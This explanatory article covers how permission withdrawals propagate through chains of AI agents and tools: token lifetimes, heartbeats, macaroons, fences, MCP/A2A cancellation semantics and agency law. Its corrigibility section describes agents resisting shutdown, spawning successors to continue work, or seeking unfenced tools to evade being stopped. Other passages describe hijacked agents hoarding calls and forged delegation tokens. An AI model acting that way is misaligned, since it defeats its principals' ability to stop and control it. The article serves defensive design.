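Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over a one-hour OAuth token that no tool checks before it expires. Compared with a five-minute token, the improvement is 7.5-fold. A tool that asked the issuer at every call would refuse sooner than one using HBHC, but HBHC's main advantage is that it keeps working when the tool can't reach the issuer. In a test on sub-agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, it cut off 49 agents at four levels within the calculated limit. It added 0.71% to the time tool calls took.

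A network fault between A and E has the same effect as a revocation, and tools can't distinguish them. Deochake suggests sending heartbeats by several routes and allowing a grace period. With these measures, wrongful refusals fell to 0.01% even when the network lost a large share of messages, but the grace period also gives a revoked agent more time. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) makes a similar compromise for a different purpose. Its agents send heartbeats to a server, which marks an agent unreachable after 2.5 intervals of silence, long enough to tolerate one lost message.

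HBHC assumes that somebody has stopped A. If A keeps running, it can keep sending heartbeats, and a thief with a copy of its heartbeat key could do so indefinitely. The issuer would then have to tell every tool to stop trusting that key. Deochake's defence is to keep the key in secure hardware.

Each credential has only one parent, so C would need one from A and another from B. That would suit both Dana and Omar, because once A stopped, C's credential for Dana's trip would fail within 40 seconds and its credential for Omar's trip would keep working.

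### A forwarder that the principal can switch off

Some systems give a program access to a resource through a capability, an unforgeable reference that works for whoever holds it. Capabilities are hard to take back because holders can pass them on freely. Operating-system researchers found a solution in the 1970s. Dana gives A a capability for a forwarder instead of one for her mailbox. The forwarder is a small program that passes each request to the mailbox and each reply back. When she switches it off at 10:00, A, E and anyone else using it lose access on their next call, and Dana doesn't need to know who they are. To be able to cut off one agent at a time, she can give each its own forwarder.

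The forwarder has to run somewhere that A doesn't control. It adds a step to every request, and if it breaks down, no request gets through. If a fault separates Dana from the forwarder but leaves A connected, A keeps its access until her instruction arrives. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, a digital identity industry group, allows for this delay. Its list of what people need to share access online includes the ability to revoke a delegated permission "modulo network partitions", meaning except while a fault has split the network.

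*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) applies much the same idea to agents. The agent never holds the credential, as in the design that Kenney and colleagues tested. A delegation server calls the mail provider with Dana's token and returns only the answer, so she can cut A off at the server.

### How many calls get through

A makes 20 calls a second. If all of them relied on Dana's permission, these are the most that could succeed after she withdrew it:

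| Arrangement | Longest delay | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| A token that lasts five minutes | 300 seconds | 6,000 |
| Three caches in a row, each refreshed every 60 seconds | 180 seconds | 3,600 |
| HBHC with a heartbeat every 10 seconds | 40 seconds | 800 |
| A credential with a budget of 50 uses | no limit | 50 |
| A notice that arrives in 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 40 |

The delay from caches is easy to underestimate because it adds up. Suppose the issuer's answer passes through a regional server and a server at the airline before it reaches T, and T and both servers each keep their copy for 60 seconds. In the worst case, each one copies the old answer just before the new one becomes available, so Dana's withdrawal takes three minutes to take effect at T. Each operator could still truthfully say that its copy is never more than a minute behind its source.

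A notice allows the fewest calls, but if it gets lost, nothing else in that arrangement stops A. Many systems therefore combine methods. With notices and five-minute tokens, A could make 40 calls if the notice arrives and up to 6,000 if it doesn't.

Parakhin compares revocation with a problem that chip designers have already solved. Each core of a processor keeps copies of data in a small, fast memory. When one core changes a value, the other cores' copies become out of date, and a coherence protocol stops the cores from using them. In Parakhin's comparison, a token is a copy of an earlier decision, and a revocation is a change that has to reach every copy. The best-known protocol labels each copy modified, exclusive, shared or invalid. Parakhin matches "modified" to an agent that may delegate a permission, "exclusive" to an agent that holds it alone, "shared" to one of several holders, and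 "invalid" to an agent whose permission has ended.

The comparison draws attention to the period when the issuer has sent out a revocation and the agent's software has not yet confirmed it. Unauthorised calls build up during that period, and an analysis that treats revocation as instantaneous leaves them out. Parakhin gives an upper limit on such calls for four methods, where v is the number of calls the agent makes per unit of time:

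```
Immediate notice:     v × network delay
Periodic checking:    v × (network delay + time between checks)
Expiry:               v × token lifetime
Limited uses:         n, the number of uses allowed
```

Only the last limit doesn't depend on the agent's speed. Parakhin then ran simulations that measure time in steps called ticks. In one, an agent that updates sales records makes 100 calls per tick, and the issuer revokes the agent's permission at the start.

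| Method | Setting | Unauthorised calls |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate notice | Network delay of 5 ticks | 500 |
| Periodic checking | Check every 23 ticks | 2,400 |
| Expiry | Token lasts 60 ticks | 6,000 |
| Limited uses | 50 uses | 50 |

These totals largely follow from the chosen settings. A hundred calls per tick for 60 ticks is 6,000, which can be calculated without running the program, and all ten runs of each method gave the same result because nothing in this scenario varied. The total for periodic checking also doesn't match the published settings, because it corresponds to a network delay of one tick. The delay for this scenario is five, which would give 2,800.

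The methods rank differently under other settings. In a simulated bank with ten agents, limited uses allowed an average of 32.3 unauthorised calls and expiry allowed 29.9. The tokens lasted 120 ticks and the revocation came at tick 100, so they had 20 ticks left. Three agents in the revoked chain, each acting about every other tick, would make about 30 calls in that time. In a third scenario, the tokens lasted 3,000 ticks but the simulation ran for only 300, so none could expire. The agents made about 2,951 unauthorised calls under expiry, compared with 16 under limited uses.

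The formulas are still a useful guide for choosing a token lifetime, but they count only the number of calls, not the damage each call can do. Parakhin points out that a hijacked agent could save its remaining uses for the most damaging actions, and one call out of a budget of 50 could be enough to empty a bank account.

### Tokens that holders can narrow and pass on offline

Some tokens let their holder make a more limited version without contacting the issuer. The best-known kind is the macaroon, which researchers at Google and elsewhere described in 2014. It uses a function called HMAC that turns a secret key and a piece of text into a short code, from which nobody can work out the key. The issuer has a secret key K. It computes the first code below, and each new restriction produces another code from the one before:

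```
code 0 = HMAC(K, token identifier)
code 1 = HMAC(code 0, "read Dana's mail")
code 2 = HMAC(code 1, "only messages from hotels")
```

A macaroon contains the identifier, the restrictions and only the latest code. If A holds code 1, it can compute code 2 and pass the narrower macaroon to E. E can't recover code 1 from code 2, so it can't remove the restriction to hotel messages, though it can add more restrictions. When E uses the macaroon, the mail provider repeats the calculation from K and compares the result with the code in the macaroon. Biscuits, a later design, do the same with digital signatures, so any tool with the issuer's public key can check one without sharing a secret.

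This suits agents, which may create sub-agents many times an hour and should give each one only the access it needs. Zhou and Zhang's survey includes CAPMAS, a system that uses macaroons to limit agents in this way.

But the mail provider took no part in making E's macaroon, so it has no record of the macaroon until E uses it. A cannot list every later copy either, because E may have passed a narrower one to somebody else. No one has a complete list of the tokens to cancel, so the delegation graph may be missing some arrows.

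The provider can cancel the original token, and then every macaroon made from it fails at any tool that checks with the provider. But if C and E both got their macaroons from A, this cancels both, even when Dana wants to stop only E. Biscuits allow finer control because each added block has its own identifier, and a tool can reject any Biscuit that contains a particular block. Somebody still has to find the identifier and send it to every tool, which has the same problems as pushed notices.

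A macaroon can also require fresh confirmation from another service. Deochake points out that this confirmation remains valid until it expires, unless someone contacts the tool to cancel it. If a tool checks tokens entirely offline, only expiry reliably ends the permission.

The OpenID Foundation's *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (7 October 2025) announced a detailed paper on agent identity. According to Parakhin, that paper describes revocation across chains of offline tokens as "largely unsolved". It also suggests limiting how many times a credential can be used, an idea that Parakhin's model builds on. Such a limit reduces what an agent can do with a token that nobody has found, though it doesn't help anyone find the token.

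Another response is to stop agents from passing tokens on, or to limit how many times they can do so. Karp (2026), in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, argues that this backfires. In Karp's example, someone with permission to read and update a database wants to query it using a program they don't fully trust. If the system won't let them create a read-only token for the program, they may give it their own token. The program could then change the data, and the logs would not show who had done it. Nobody could revoke the program's access without also revoking the user's. Karp would instead ask people to follow a policy on delegation, and keep a record of the exceptions.

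### The experience of web certificates

Web browsers have faced the same problem since the 1990s. When someone visits a bank's website, the site presents a certificate issued by a company called a certificate authority, which vouches that a particular key belongs to that site. If a thief copies the key, the authority can revoke the certificate, but notice of the revocation then has to reach every browser.

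At first, certificate authorities published lists of revoked certificates for browsers to download. The lists grew long, and browsers kept old copies. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), standardised in 1999, let a browser check a single certificate, much as introspection does for a token. These checks slowed browsing and showed the authorities which sites people were visiting. The authorities' servers also sometimes failed to respond, and most browsers then loaded the page anyway, because refusing would have made many legitimate sites unreachable during an outage. But an attacker who can impersonate a site can often block the OCSP request too, and these browsers would then accept the revoked certificate.

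In 2012 Chrome stopped making these checks by default and began relying on a short list of revoked certificates that Google sent to the browser. Three years later, Yabing Liu and co-authors tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system and found that many desktop browsers often failed to check for revocation and that none of the mobile browsers ever did. They also found that Chrome's list covered only 0.35% of all revocations.

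The industry has since moved towards certificates that expire sooner. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on their rules, adopted a timetable that cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 200 on 15 March 2026 and will cut it to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to hundreds of millions of websites, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025. Since January 2026, it has offered certificates that last about six days to anyone. Under the Forum's rules, certificates that last seven days or less need no revocation information.

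Pushed lists have also improved. Since 2025, desktop Firefox has regularly downloaded a compressed record of revoked certificates that is far more complete than Chrome's early list. The web still uses more than one method, but it has largely moved away from asking the issuer each time.

Companies that run tools for agents have a similar incentive to let requests through when they can't check whether a permission has been revoked. An airline that refuses bookings during a fault loses sales, whereas the harm from accepting a revoked permission falls mostly on someone else. Giving permissions short lifetimes avoids that choice, but the lifetimes would have to be much shorter for agents than for websites, because A could make more than ten million calls in six days.

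### Agent standards in late 2026

According to Sweeney's July 2026 draft, no existing standard can cancel a whole tree of delegated permissions in under a second. The IETF's standard for exchanging tokens leaves revocation to whoever builds the system. All the proposals described here for filling this gap are Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that individuals can submit and that expire after six months unless renewed.

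Chen and Su of China Mobile make the most direct proposal. A single request to an authorization server specifies the agent to revoke, the reason, and how many levels of sub-agents to include. A depth of 0 covers only the named agent, and −1 includes every sub-agent below it. The request can also suspend an agent for a set time or remove only some of its permissions. The reply lists the affected agents and any failures, whereas the 2013 standard returns little more than a success code.

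Neither setting would be right for Dana. E could keep its token if the depth were 0. With −1, the request would work as a tree cascade and could end C's work for Omar, because it has no field for sparing a sub-agent that also has authority from someone else. The draft's security section contains only "TBD" (to be decided), and the draft expired on 29 October 2026.

Sato's *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems* (2026) also describes a cascade in which one decision stops a whole tree of agents. The draft, which is valid until 30 December, names seven kinds of event that trigger a revocation, including an order from the operator and an agent's failure to respond. A trusted central component approves every new sub-agent and checks that it has no tools its parent lacks. It also limits how many further levels of sub-agents each one can create, the kind of restriction Karp warns against.

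Sweeney chooses to involve a server every time an agent delegates, so that the server can cancel everything below a given point at once. Sweeney contrasts this with letting agents narrow their tokens offline, as with macaroons, which removes the need for the server but gives up that control.

The records a cascade follows also have to be accurate. In February 2026, a report to the OAuth working group's mailing list described a flaw in the token exchange standard. A compromised agent could combine tokens from two separate chains to obtain a properly signed token for a delegation that never took place. A revocation that relied on this false record could miss the agent actually using the permission.

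In June 2026, the IETF gave its OAuth working group a new charter that explicitly covers agents acting for users. Another group met that month to discuss how agents should prove their identity and permissions. Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on some part of the problem.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked companies how agents differ from other software and which standards would need to change. In September NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. NIST also argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them. On 27 October Harold Booth and three colleagues published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*,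 the second post in a NIST series on agents' identity and authorization. The post is not binding, and companies whose agents work together still have to agree on how to pass on a revocation.

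## Stopping work that is already under way

At 9:58, two minutes before Dana withdraws permission, C asks T to hold a seat for her. T will hold the seat until 10:30 and then buy it with the card details C supplied. At 10:00 the issuer revokes the token C used to request the hold, and A exits. C asks T to cancel the hold, and T acknowledges the request. Each of these steps works as intended, but T can still buy the seat at 10:30.

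### What each signal proves

Revoking the token stops C from making new requests with it. But T checked the token at 9:58, when it accepted the hold, and may not check it again. A timer on the airline's computers will start the purchase. Zhu and Wang point out that a token can authorise a later step that goes ahead without the token being checked again.

A's exit means only that one program has stopped on one computer. The purchase doesn't depend on A still running, because A had handed the flight booking to C, and C had placed the hold with T.

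T's acknowledgement seems like better evidence because T would make the purchase, but its meaning depends on the standard that C and T use to communicate. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool turn a long job into a task that the agent can check on later. Under MCP's *Tasks*, the tool's server must acknowledge a cancellation but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". After the acknowledgement, the task may still have the status "working", and it may end as "completed" if the work finishes before the cancellation takes effect. T could acknowledge C's request at 10:00, buy the seat at 10:30 and still comply with the standard.

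A2A, a standard for agents that pass tasks to one another, offers no stronger guarantee than MCP that a task will stop. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* says the server attempts the cancellation, but "success is not guaranteed". The server does return the task's updated status, or an error if it is too late to cancel, so C learns more than it would from MCP's empty reply. Neither standard could easily offer a stronger guarantee, because a job may finish before the cancellation request arrives.

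MCP's rules can also leave C without information it needs. They let C delete its records of a task as soon as it sends the cancellation, and don't require it to check how the task ended. For ordinary requests, which a tool answers directly, MCP advises the caller to ignore any response that arrives after a cancellation. If C cancelled an ordinary purchase request too late, it could discard the confirmation that Dana had bought a ticket.

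Stop commands built into agent software are no more dependable. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks and found that their stop commands did not reliably prevent later effects.

Non-AI systems have the same gap. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) paused work just after a system had authorised it, waited until the system reported that the relevant change was complete, and then let the work continue. NATS, which passes messages between programs, reported no stored or pending messages, but work it had already handed out still produced output in all 30 trials. In Kafka, which stores streams of events, every server in the test had removed a permission, but an earlier request still wrote data in all ten trials. Kubernetes saved a request made under an old permission in all 30 trials. Santos-Grueiro chose the timing deliberately, so the trials show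 that late effects are possible but not how common they are.

### Orphans, idle computers and numbered locks

Programmers have dealt with work that outlives its caller since the early days of networked computing. A remote procedure call lets a program run a procedure on another computer. If the calling computer crashes, the procedure may keep running even though its result is no longer awaited. Bruce Nelson's 1981 doctoral thesis on remote procedure calls examined several ways to get rid of these "orphans". In one, a computer that restarts announces a new epoch, or numbered period, and other computers end any work it started in an earlier epoch. In another, each call may run only for a limited time unless the caller extends it.

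An operator could also wait for all the work to finish, but would need a way to tell when it has. In 1980 Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published a method for computations that start at one process and spread through messages. Each process acknowledges every message it receives, but holds back its acknowledgement of the message that set it to work until it is idle and has received acknowledgements for everything it sent. Once the starting process has received acknowledgements for all its messages, the whole computation is over. Asking each process whether it is idle wouldn't be enough, because they may all be idle while a message that will set one of them working again is still in transit.

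Dana needs something slightly different, because C should keep working on Omar's flights after her work has ended. Every program might also be idle at 10:15 while T's timer is still set for 10:30.

A fencing token is a number that lets a server refuse requests that arrive too late. Suppose a lock service lets one program at a time edit a file, and gives each program a higher number than the one before. A program with number 41 freezes and its lock expires. Another program receives number 42 and writes to the file. When the first program resumes, it has not detected that its lock expired, so it tries to write. The file server has already accepted 42, so it refuses 41. This works only because the file server checks the number itself.

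### Retiring a permission step by step

Zhu and Wang's protocol, published in September 2026, combines these ideas. It is meant to establish that a withdrawn permission can't cause new effects at any tool on a specified list.

Each root's permission has an epoch number. Suppose Dana's is 7. At 10:00 a central ledger retires epoch 7 and moves her root to epoch 8, in a single step that survives a crash. After that, nobody can use epoch 7 to issue or extend a permission. In the same step, the ledger finalizes the list of tools and companies the shutdown must cover and the list of messages agents have already sent under epoch 7. No agent has any authority under epoch 8 until Dana grants it.

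Retiring the epoch does not affect the hold on the seat, because C placed it while epoch 7 was valid. T therefore also needs a fence, which is a recorded rule to reject anything that relies on Dana's epoch 7. T applies the rule whenever it accepts a request, starts a scheduled job or commits a purchase. It writes the fence and its purchases into the same ordered log, so the log shows whether each purchase came before or after the fence, even if T's clock differs from the ledger's. If T installs the fence two seconds after 10:00, it will refuse the purchase at 10:30. But a purchase it committed one second after 10:00 would stand, even though Dana had already withdrawn permission.

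The fence can stop the purchase only if T checks permission again at 10:30, which makes that check the commit point. If T relies on the 9:58 check, the commit point has already passed, even though no money has moved. T might still delete the hold in response to C's cancellation, but a permission check would not trigger the deletion. The airline decides which check counts when it designs the tool. It could also make the hold lapse at 10:30 unless C confirms it. T would then check C's permission when the confirmation arrived.

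Once the fences are in place, each company on the list looks for anything that could still act on Dana's permission, including running tasks, queue entries, timers, reservations and credentials that agents have passed on. The company must then account for each item as ended, blocked by the fence, or moved to another root's permission. If T committed a purchase before installing the fence, it must issue a signed receipt for that exact purchase, showing where it falls in the log. Any other item counts as open or unknown.

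Even accurate lists can miss a message travelling between two companies. Suppose C sends T another booking request one second before ten. C's company lists its unfinished work just after the request leaves, and the airline lists its own just before the request arrives. Neither list includes the booking, which is about to start. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message its own identifier and require exactly one of three outcomes for each: the receiving company accepted it into a listed piece of work, rejected it at a fence, or let it expire under an enforced deadline. Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

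The protocol combines all this evidence into one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that nothing on the list can cause a new effect under the retired permission. "Not quiescent" means that something still can. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting longer never turns missing evidence into success. For Dana's seat, assuming that everything else has been settled, the verdicts would be:

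| Evidence from T | Verdict | Does Dana have a ticket? |
|---|---|---|
| A fence that will block the purchase at 10:30 | Quiescent | No |
| No fence, and the hold is still open | Not quiescent | Not yet |
| An acknowledged cancellation and nothing else | Indeterminate | Nobody can tell |
| A receipt for a purchase committed before the fence | Quiescent | Yes |

Dana could therefore receive a verdict of quiescent and still own a ticket she doesn't want.

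### Moving shared work to Omar

Suppose C also monitors fares between London and Lisbon for Dana and Omar. It started the monitor under Dana's permission, but Omar's would have been enough. If Dana withdraws hers, the rule about surviving routes in the delegation graph lets C continue, but it doesn't change whose permission the monitor runs under.

For each piece of work, Zhu and Wang record every minimal set of roots whose permission would justify it and, separately, which of those sets the work is using.

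| Work | Sets of roots that are enough | In use | After Dana withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare monitor | {Dana} or {Omar} | {Dana} | Can move to Omar |
| Hold on Dana's seat | {Dana} | {Dana} | Must stop |
| Purchase over £1,000 | {Dana, her manager} | {Dana, her manager} | Must stop |

Unlike VERA's calculation, this record can represent joint approvals. Dana's and her manager's approvals form a single set, so the purchase loses its support if either of them withdraws.

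Before Omar's permission can replace Dana's, the system must make a new decision that it covers the monitor, and confirm that it is current and doesn't depend on Dana's epoch 7. The system then replaces {Dana} with {Omar} in a single step and issues a single-use receipt. The monitor therefore never runs without a permission, or claims Omar's while using Dana's. If C has given part of the monitoring to sub-agents, the same switch must cover them or they need their own receipts.

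The work also must not change when it moves. C can't turn a fare monitor into a ticket purchase. It can't move the hold on Dana's seat to Omar either, because Omar never gave permission to buy Dana a seat.

However, any information inside the work moves with it. If the monitor's instructions include Dana's name and travel dates, those details will still be there when the monitor runs under Omar's permission. Zhu and Wang's guarantee covers authority to act and explicitly does not cover erasing information.

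### Checks of a prototype

Zhu and Wang built a prototype and wrote 17 test cases, each with an expected outcome. The prototype matched all 17.

The most informative cases compared different ways of stopping the same job. In each, a separate program scheduled the job, acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to carry out the job anyway. The job went through in both runs where cancellation was the only control, and in the single run where the prototype retired the epoch but had no fence at the tool. When the prototype retired the epoch and had a fence at the tool, the tool rejected the job in both runs. It also rejected the job after a restart, and when a program was working from an old copy of the records that it had opened before the withdrawal. The job was already scheduled every time, so the fence accounts for the difference.

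In another test, the prototype moved a piece of work from one root to an independent root that had since renewed its permission, and the work continued only under the renewed permission. The prototype refused a job that needed the approval of two roots but presented only one.

The researchers also wrote a separate program that used the record of each test to check independently whether the outcome was right. Its results matched the prototype's on all 17 tests. They then altered the records in 44 ways, for example by changing the order of events so that a message was sent after the epoch had been retired. Each time, they recalculated the codes that would normally reveal tampering, so the fault could be detected only from the events themselves. The program rejected all 44 altered versions.

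These results show that a prototype follows its own rules in cases its designers chose. The prototype's effects were entries in a file, and the tests involved no real purchases or outside services. Zhu and Wang also prove that a verdict of "quiescent" is always correct. The proof covers far more situations than 17 tests could, but it depends on nine assumptions about how the ledger, tools and messages behave.

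### Missing paths and uncooperative tools

The hardest assumption to meet is that the list covers every path to an effect. If C had also placed a hold through another airline's unlisted tool, the protocol could return a verdict of quiescent while a purchase was still pending there. Zhu and Wang's proof does not cover unlisted paths, and they leave companies to find them through audits.

Even a careful analysis can miss requests that are already in progress, as Santos-Grueiro's initial model of Kafka did. It treated a revocation as complete once every server had applied it. The model was right about the servers, but it left out requests that had passed the permission check and hadn't yet written their data. Santos-Grueiro then added a gate that blocks new uses of the old permission and waits for those requests to finish before it reports success. In ten trials with the gate, there were no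 late writes, and all the work that should have finished did. The experiment covered only one way of writing data on a fixed set of servers, so other paths through Kafka might need their own gates.

Agent standards can make the list harder to draw up. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, the version of 28 July 2026 no longer has a command for listing tasks. To check on a task or cancel it, C needs the identifier it received when the task began, and MCP allows C to delete that identifier as soon as it sends a cancellation. A2A has a command for listing the tasks that a caller is allowed to see, but C may need a valid credential to use it, and the issuer has just revoked C's. It would be safer to collect the list before revoking the token, or to keep a separate credential that can only look up tasks.

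Tools at other companies also have to install fences and issue receipts, which the cancellation rules in MCP and A2A don't require. Sometimes the company already has a suitable control but doesn't offer it to agents. Santos-Grueiro checked whether the safety controls on 20 operations carried over from each service's main programming interface to the tool an agent would use. The agent tools kept the control in 11 cases, weakened it in two, omitted it in two and moved the decision elsewhere in five.

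On GitHub, for example, developers review proposed changes before merging them into a project. GitHub's main interface accepts a condition that blocks the merge if someone has altered the change since the review. The MCP tool that Santos-Grueiro tested doesn't offer this condition, and an agent can't make up for that by checking the change repeatedly, because someone could alter it after the last check. In 25 trials, requests without the condition always merged the altered version, while requests with it never did.

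If a tool offers no fence, no expiry and no way to inspect its work, outsiders can't determine whether the work has stopped. Zhu and Wang prove this by comparing two situations that look identical from outside: T either has nothing left to do for Dana or still has one delayed purchase to make. Anyone who would declare her work finished in the first situation would also declare it finished, wrongly, in the second. The only safe verdict is therefore "indeterminate", and it may stay that way permanently.

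Dana may still be able to stop the purchase at another step. The protocol doesn't need a fence at every step, as long as every path to an effect passes through at least one. T can't complete the purchase without a payment, so if Dana had given C a virtual card number, she could switch it off before 10:30. Her bank would then act as the fence, unless T had already taken the money.

### Relying on agents to pass a stop on

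Agents could also tell their sub-agents to stop. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) made this a requirement for safe AI systems. A system is corrigible, in the paper's sense, if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. An agent with a goal will usually achieve less of it after being switched off, so it has an incentive to prevent the shutdown. It could also shut down when told to and leave behind another agent that continues the work.

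For this reason, Soares and colleagues wanted shutdown behaviour to carry over to any subsystem an agent creates and to any modified version of itself. They analysed several ways to define an agent's goals so that it would meet this requirement, shut down safely, and have no incentive to press its shutdown button or prevent others from pressing it. *New paper* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the research, acknowledged that no proposal had yet met all the requirements.

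If A tells E to stop, E can do what a fence can't, which is to abandon a booking at a hotel that nobody put on the list and report what it has already done. But A has to send the message before it exits. If A shut down the instant Dana withdrew permission, it would have obeyed her without telling C and E to stop. Each agent further along the chain also has to pass the message on, and one that has crashed or misread it may not.

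The requirement also doesn't fit Dana's agents exactly. Soares and colleagues wrote about subsystems that an agent creates, but C existed before A gave it any work. C also serves Omar, so it should stop some of its work without shutting down. The purchase at 10:30 depends on a timer, so even a fully cooperative C can only ask T to cancel it.

A fence works regardless of the agent's goals, which is a considerable advantage while nobody has a dependable way to make agents corrigible. But an agent trying to avoid being stopped might search for a tool without a fence, which would make any gap in the list of fenced tools matter much more. Companies that run capable agents therefore have reason to want both fences and corrigibility, since a corrigible agent wouldn't look for the gap.

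### Undoing what has already happened

If T has already bought the seat, Dana can give C a narrow permission under epoch 8 to cancel the ticket. T's fence rejects only requests from the retired epoch, so it would accept the cancellation and still refuse any request left over from the morning.

Database researchers call this kind of repair "compensation". In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described sagas, long transactions divided into smaller steps. Each step takes effect on its own and has a matching step that compensates for it. If a trip falls through after a system has booked a flight, a room and a car, the system cancels the car, then the room, then the flight. Other people may have acted on the bookings in the meantime, so this doesn't restore things exactly as they were.

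Compensation can fail if it comes too early. Suppose that at 10:10 C asks T to cancel Dana's ticket. T finds no ticket and replies that there is nothing to cancel, but at 10:30 the timer triggers the purchase. T should therefore install the fence first, then check whether the purchase went through, and cancel the ticket only if it did. Repeating a cancellation can also cause problems, such as the airline paying the refund twice. Giving each cancellation an identifier lets T recognise a repeat and return the earlier result.

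How much money Dana gets back depends on the fare and on where she is flying. A 2012 US rule requires airlines to either hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or allow free cancellation within 24 hours, as long as the customer books at least a week before departure. The European Union's 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases doesn't cover air tickets. Who bears any remaining cost depends partly on agency law.

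Some effects besides disclosures also have no compensating step. A hotel can refund an unused room, but it can't sell the room for a night that has passed. If A permanently deleted a file that had no backup, nobody can restore it. Agents can reduce such losses by leaving the steps that can't be undone until the end. If A makes refundable bookings first, then checks its permission again before each email, deletion or non-refundable payment, a withdrawal halfway through will leave Dana with less that she can't undo.

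## What agency law says about acts done before notice arrives

Suppose T sells C a seat for Dana at 10:04, before anyone has told the airline that she withdrew permission at 10:00. A fence can't help once the sale has gone through. Either Dana pays for a ticket she doesn't want, or the airline or one of the companies in between bears the loss. Judges have settled similar disputes about human agents since the nineteenth century.

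Agency law determines when one person's acts bind another. Separate rules govern withdrawing consent to the use of personal data. The best-known American summary of agency law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), which courts often follow, although it isn't legislation. According to DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, the basic rules are similar across common-law countries. Under these rules, agents are people or companies, so for now we can treat A as Dana's assistant, C as a travel agent and T as a clerk at the airline.

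### When an agent's own authority ends

An agent has actual authority if, when acting, it reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done, based on what the principal has communicated. Under section 3.10 of the Restatement, Dana can end A's authority by telling A, even if she had agreed not to. She might owe damages for breaking that agreement, but A could no longer act for her.

The revocation takes effect when A "has notice of it". If Dana's message doesn't reach A until 10:06, A still has actual authority at 10:04, and a purchase made then binds her. Notice is broader than knowledge because it includes facts a person has reason to know. Under section 3.09, authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If A tried to open Dana's mailbox at 10:01 and her provider replied that she had revoked access, A might have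 to infer that she no longer wanted the flight either. An error message that could equally mean an expired token would be weaker evidence of that.

C is a subagent, which section 3.15 defines as someone an agent appoints to do work the agent had agreed to do for the principal. A can appoint C only with actual or apparent authority to do so, and is then responsible to Dana for C's conduct. C also becomes Dana's agent, so the rule about notice seems to apply to C separately. C's legal authority for Dana's trip may therefore last until notice reaches C, even though a delegation graph would show it ending at 10:00. If A failed to pass the notice on, Dana's complaint is against A.

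### When a seller can rely on authority that has ended

An agent can sometimes bind a principal after losing actual authority. Higgins gives an example in *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*. A collector asks a friend to bid up to £75 for a table and writes to tell the auctioneers. The day before the sale, the collector finds a similar table elsewhere and cancels the arrangement but tells only the friend. The friend bids anyway and gets the table for £40. The collector has to pay because the auctioneers had his letter and no reason to doubt it.

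The Restatement calls this apparent authority. It exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. Under section 3.11, apparent authority can outlast actual authority, and it ends when the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority.

For the seat at 10:04, the results would be:

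| Who has notice of the withdrawal | Does C have actual authority? | Does the ticket bind Dana? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither C nor the airline | Yes | Yes |
| C only | No | Only if C has apparent authority |
| C and the airline | No | No |

In the middle row, Dana could try to recover her loss from C, who had a duty to stay within C's actual authority.

Whether C has apparent authority depends on what Dana has done, not on C's own assurances, and Dana may never have dealt with the airline. DeMott describes a 2006 case in which a company let a man from another business use an email address at its domain. He ordered old railway cars from CSX, a rail company, and his cheque for $115,757 bounced. CSX sued the company that had supplied the address and lost, because an email address doesn't show that its holder may commit a company to a large purchase; a job title would have been better evidence.

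A bare access token may be more like the email address. A credential that names Dana, the route and a spending limit is closer to a job title. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes verifiable records of this kind so that sellers have less need to rely on appearances, though it notes uncertainty about how courts will adapt agency law to AI agents. But if the record gave an expiry time of 10:02, the airline would have trouble arguing that it reasonably relied on the record at 10:04.

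The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, lead to a similar result, whatever the principal did or didn't do to create the belief. According to Unilex's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*, the end of an agent's authority doesn't affect a third party unless the third party "knew or ought to have known of it". Under the same article, the agent may still do whatever is necessary to prevent harm to the principal. If these rules applied to Dana's arrangement, C could therefore cancel a refundable ticket at 10:05 without fresh permission from her.

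### Two cases about principals who lost capacity

In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a husband led a shopkeeper to believe that his wife could buy goods on his credit. He then became insane, and while he was in a mental home she ordered boots and shoes from the shopkeeper, who had not heard about his condition. After the husband recovered, the shopkeeper sued him for the price and won.

The three appeal judges agreed that the husband must pay but disagreed about why. Lord Justice Brett thought the husband's insanity had ended his wife's authority, but that he had to bear the loss because his representation had caused it. Lord Justice Cotton didn't decide whether her authority had ended, because he thought the husband was liable either way until the shopkeeper had notice. Lord Justice Bramwell thought she had never lost her authority.

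In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), the agents bore the loss. Toynbee hired solicitors to defend him against a threatened defamation claim, then became insane before the claim began. The solicitors didn't know this and filed a defence. When they found out, they told the other side, who asked the court to make the solicitors pay the costs of the wasted proceedings. The Court of Appeal ordered them to pay, although they had acted in good faith.

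The court relied on a rule from 1857 that anyone who claims to act for another person implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so, and is liable if they don't. Reynolds notes in *Breach of Warranty of Authority in Modern Times* that this liability is strict, so it doesn't depend on carelessness. An agent can avoid it with a disclaimer, according to the Law Gazette, and it doesn't arise if the other side knows the agent lacks authority. English judges still apply this reasoning to solicitors, although Warents (2025) argues in *An Unwarranted Approach* that this is wrong.

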